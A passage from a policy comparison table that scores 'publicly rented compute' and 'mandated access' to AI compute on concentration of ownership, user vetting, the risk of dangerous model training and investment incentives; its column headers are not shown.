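| Publicly rented compute | 0: users still depend on the same providers | +1: the programme can vet its users | 0: current programmes are too small for frontier training | 0: it adds demand, but at first mostly moves existing compute |
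| Mandated access | +2 with a reserve for smaller developers, otherwise +1: owners lose the right to exclude rivals but keep the machines | +1 with published safety conditions, –1 if owners must serve everyone | –1: more developers can train dangerous models | –1: it lowers the profit from successful sites, especially if regulators set low prices |
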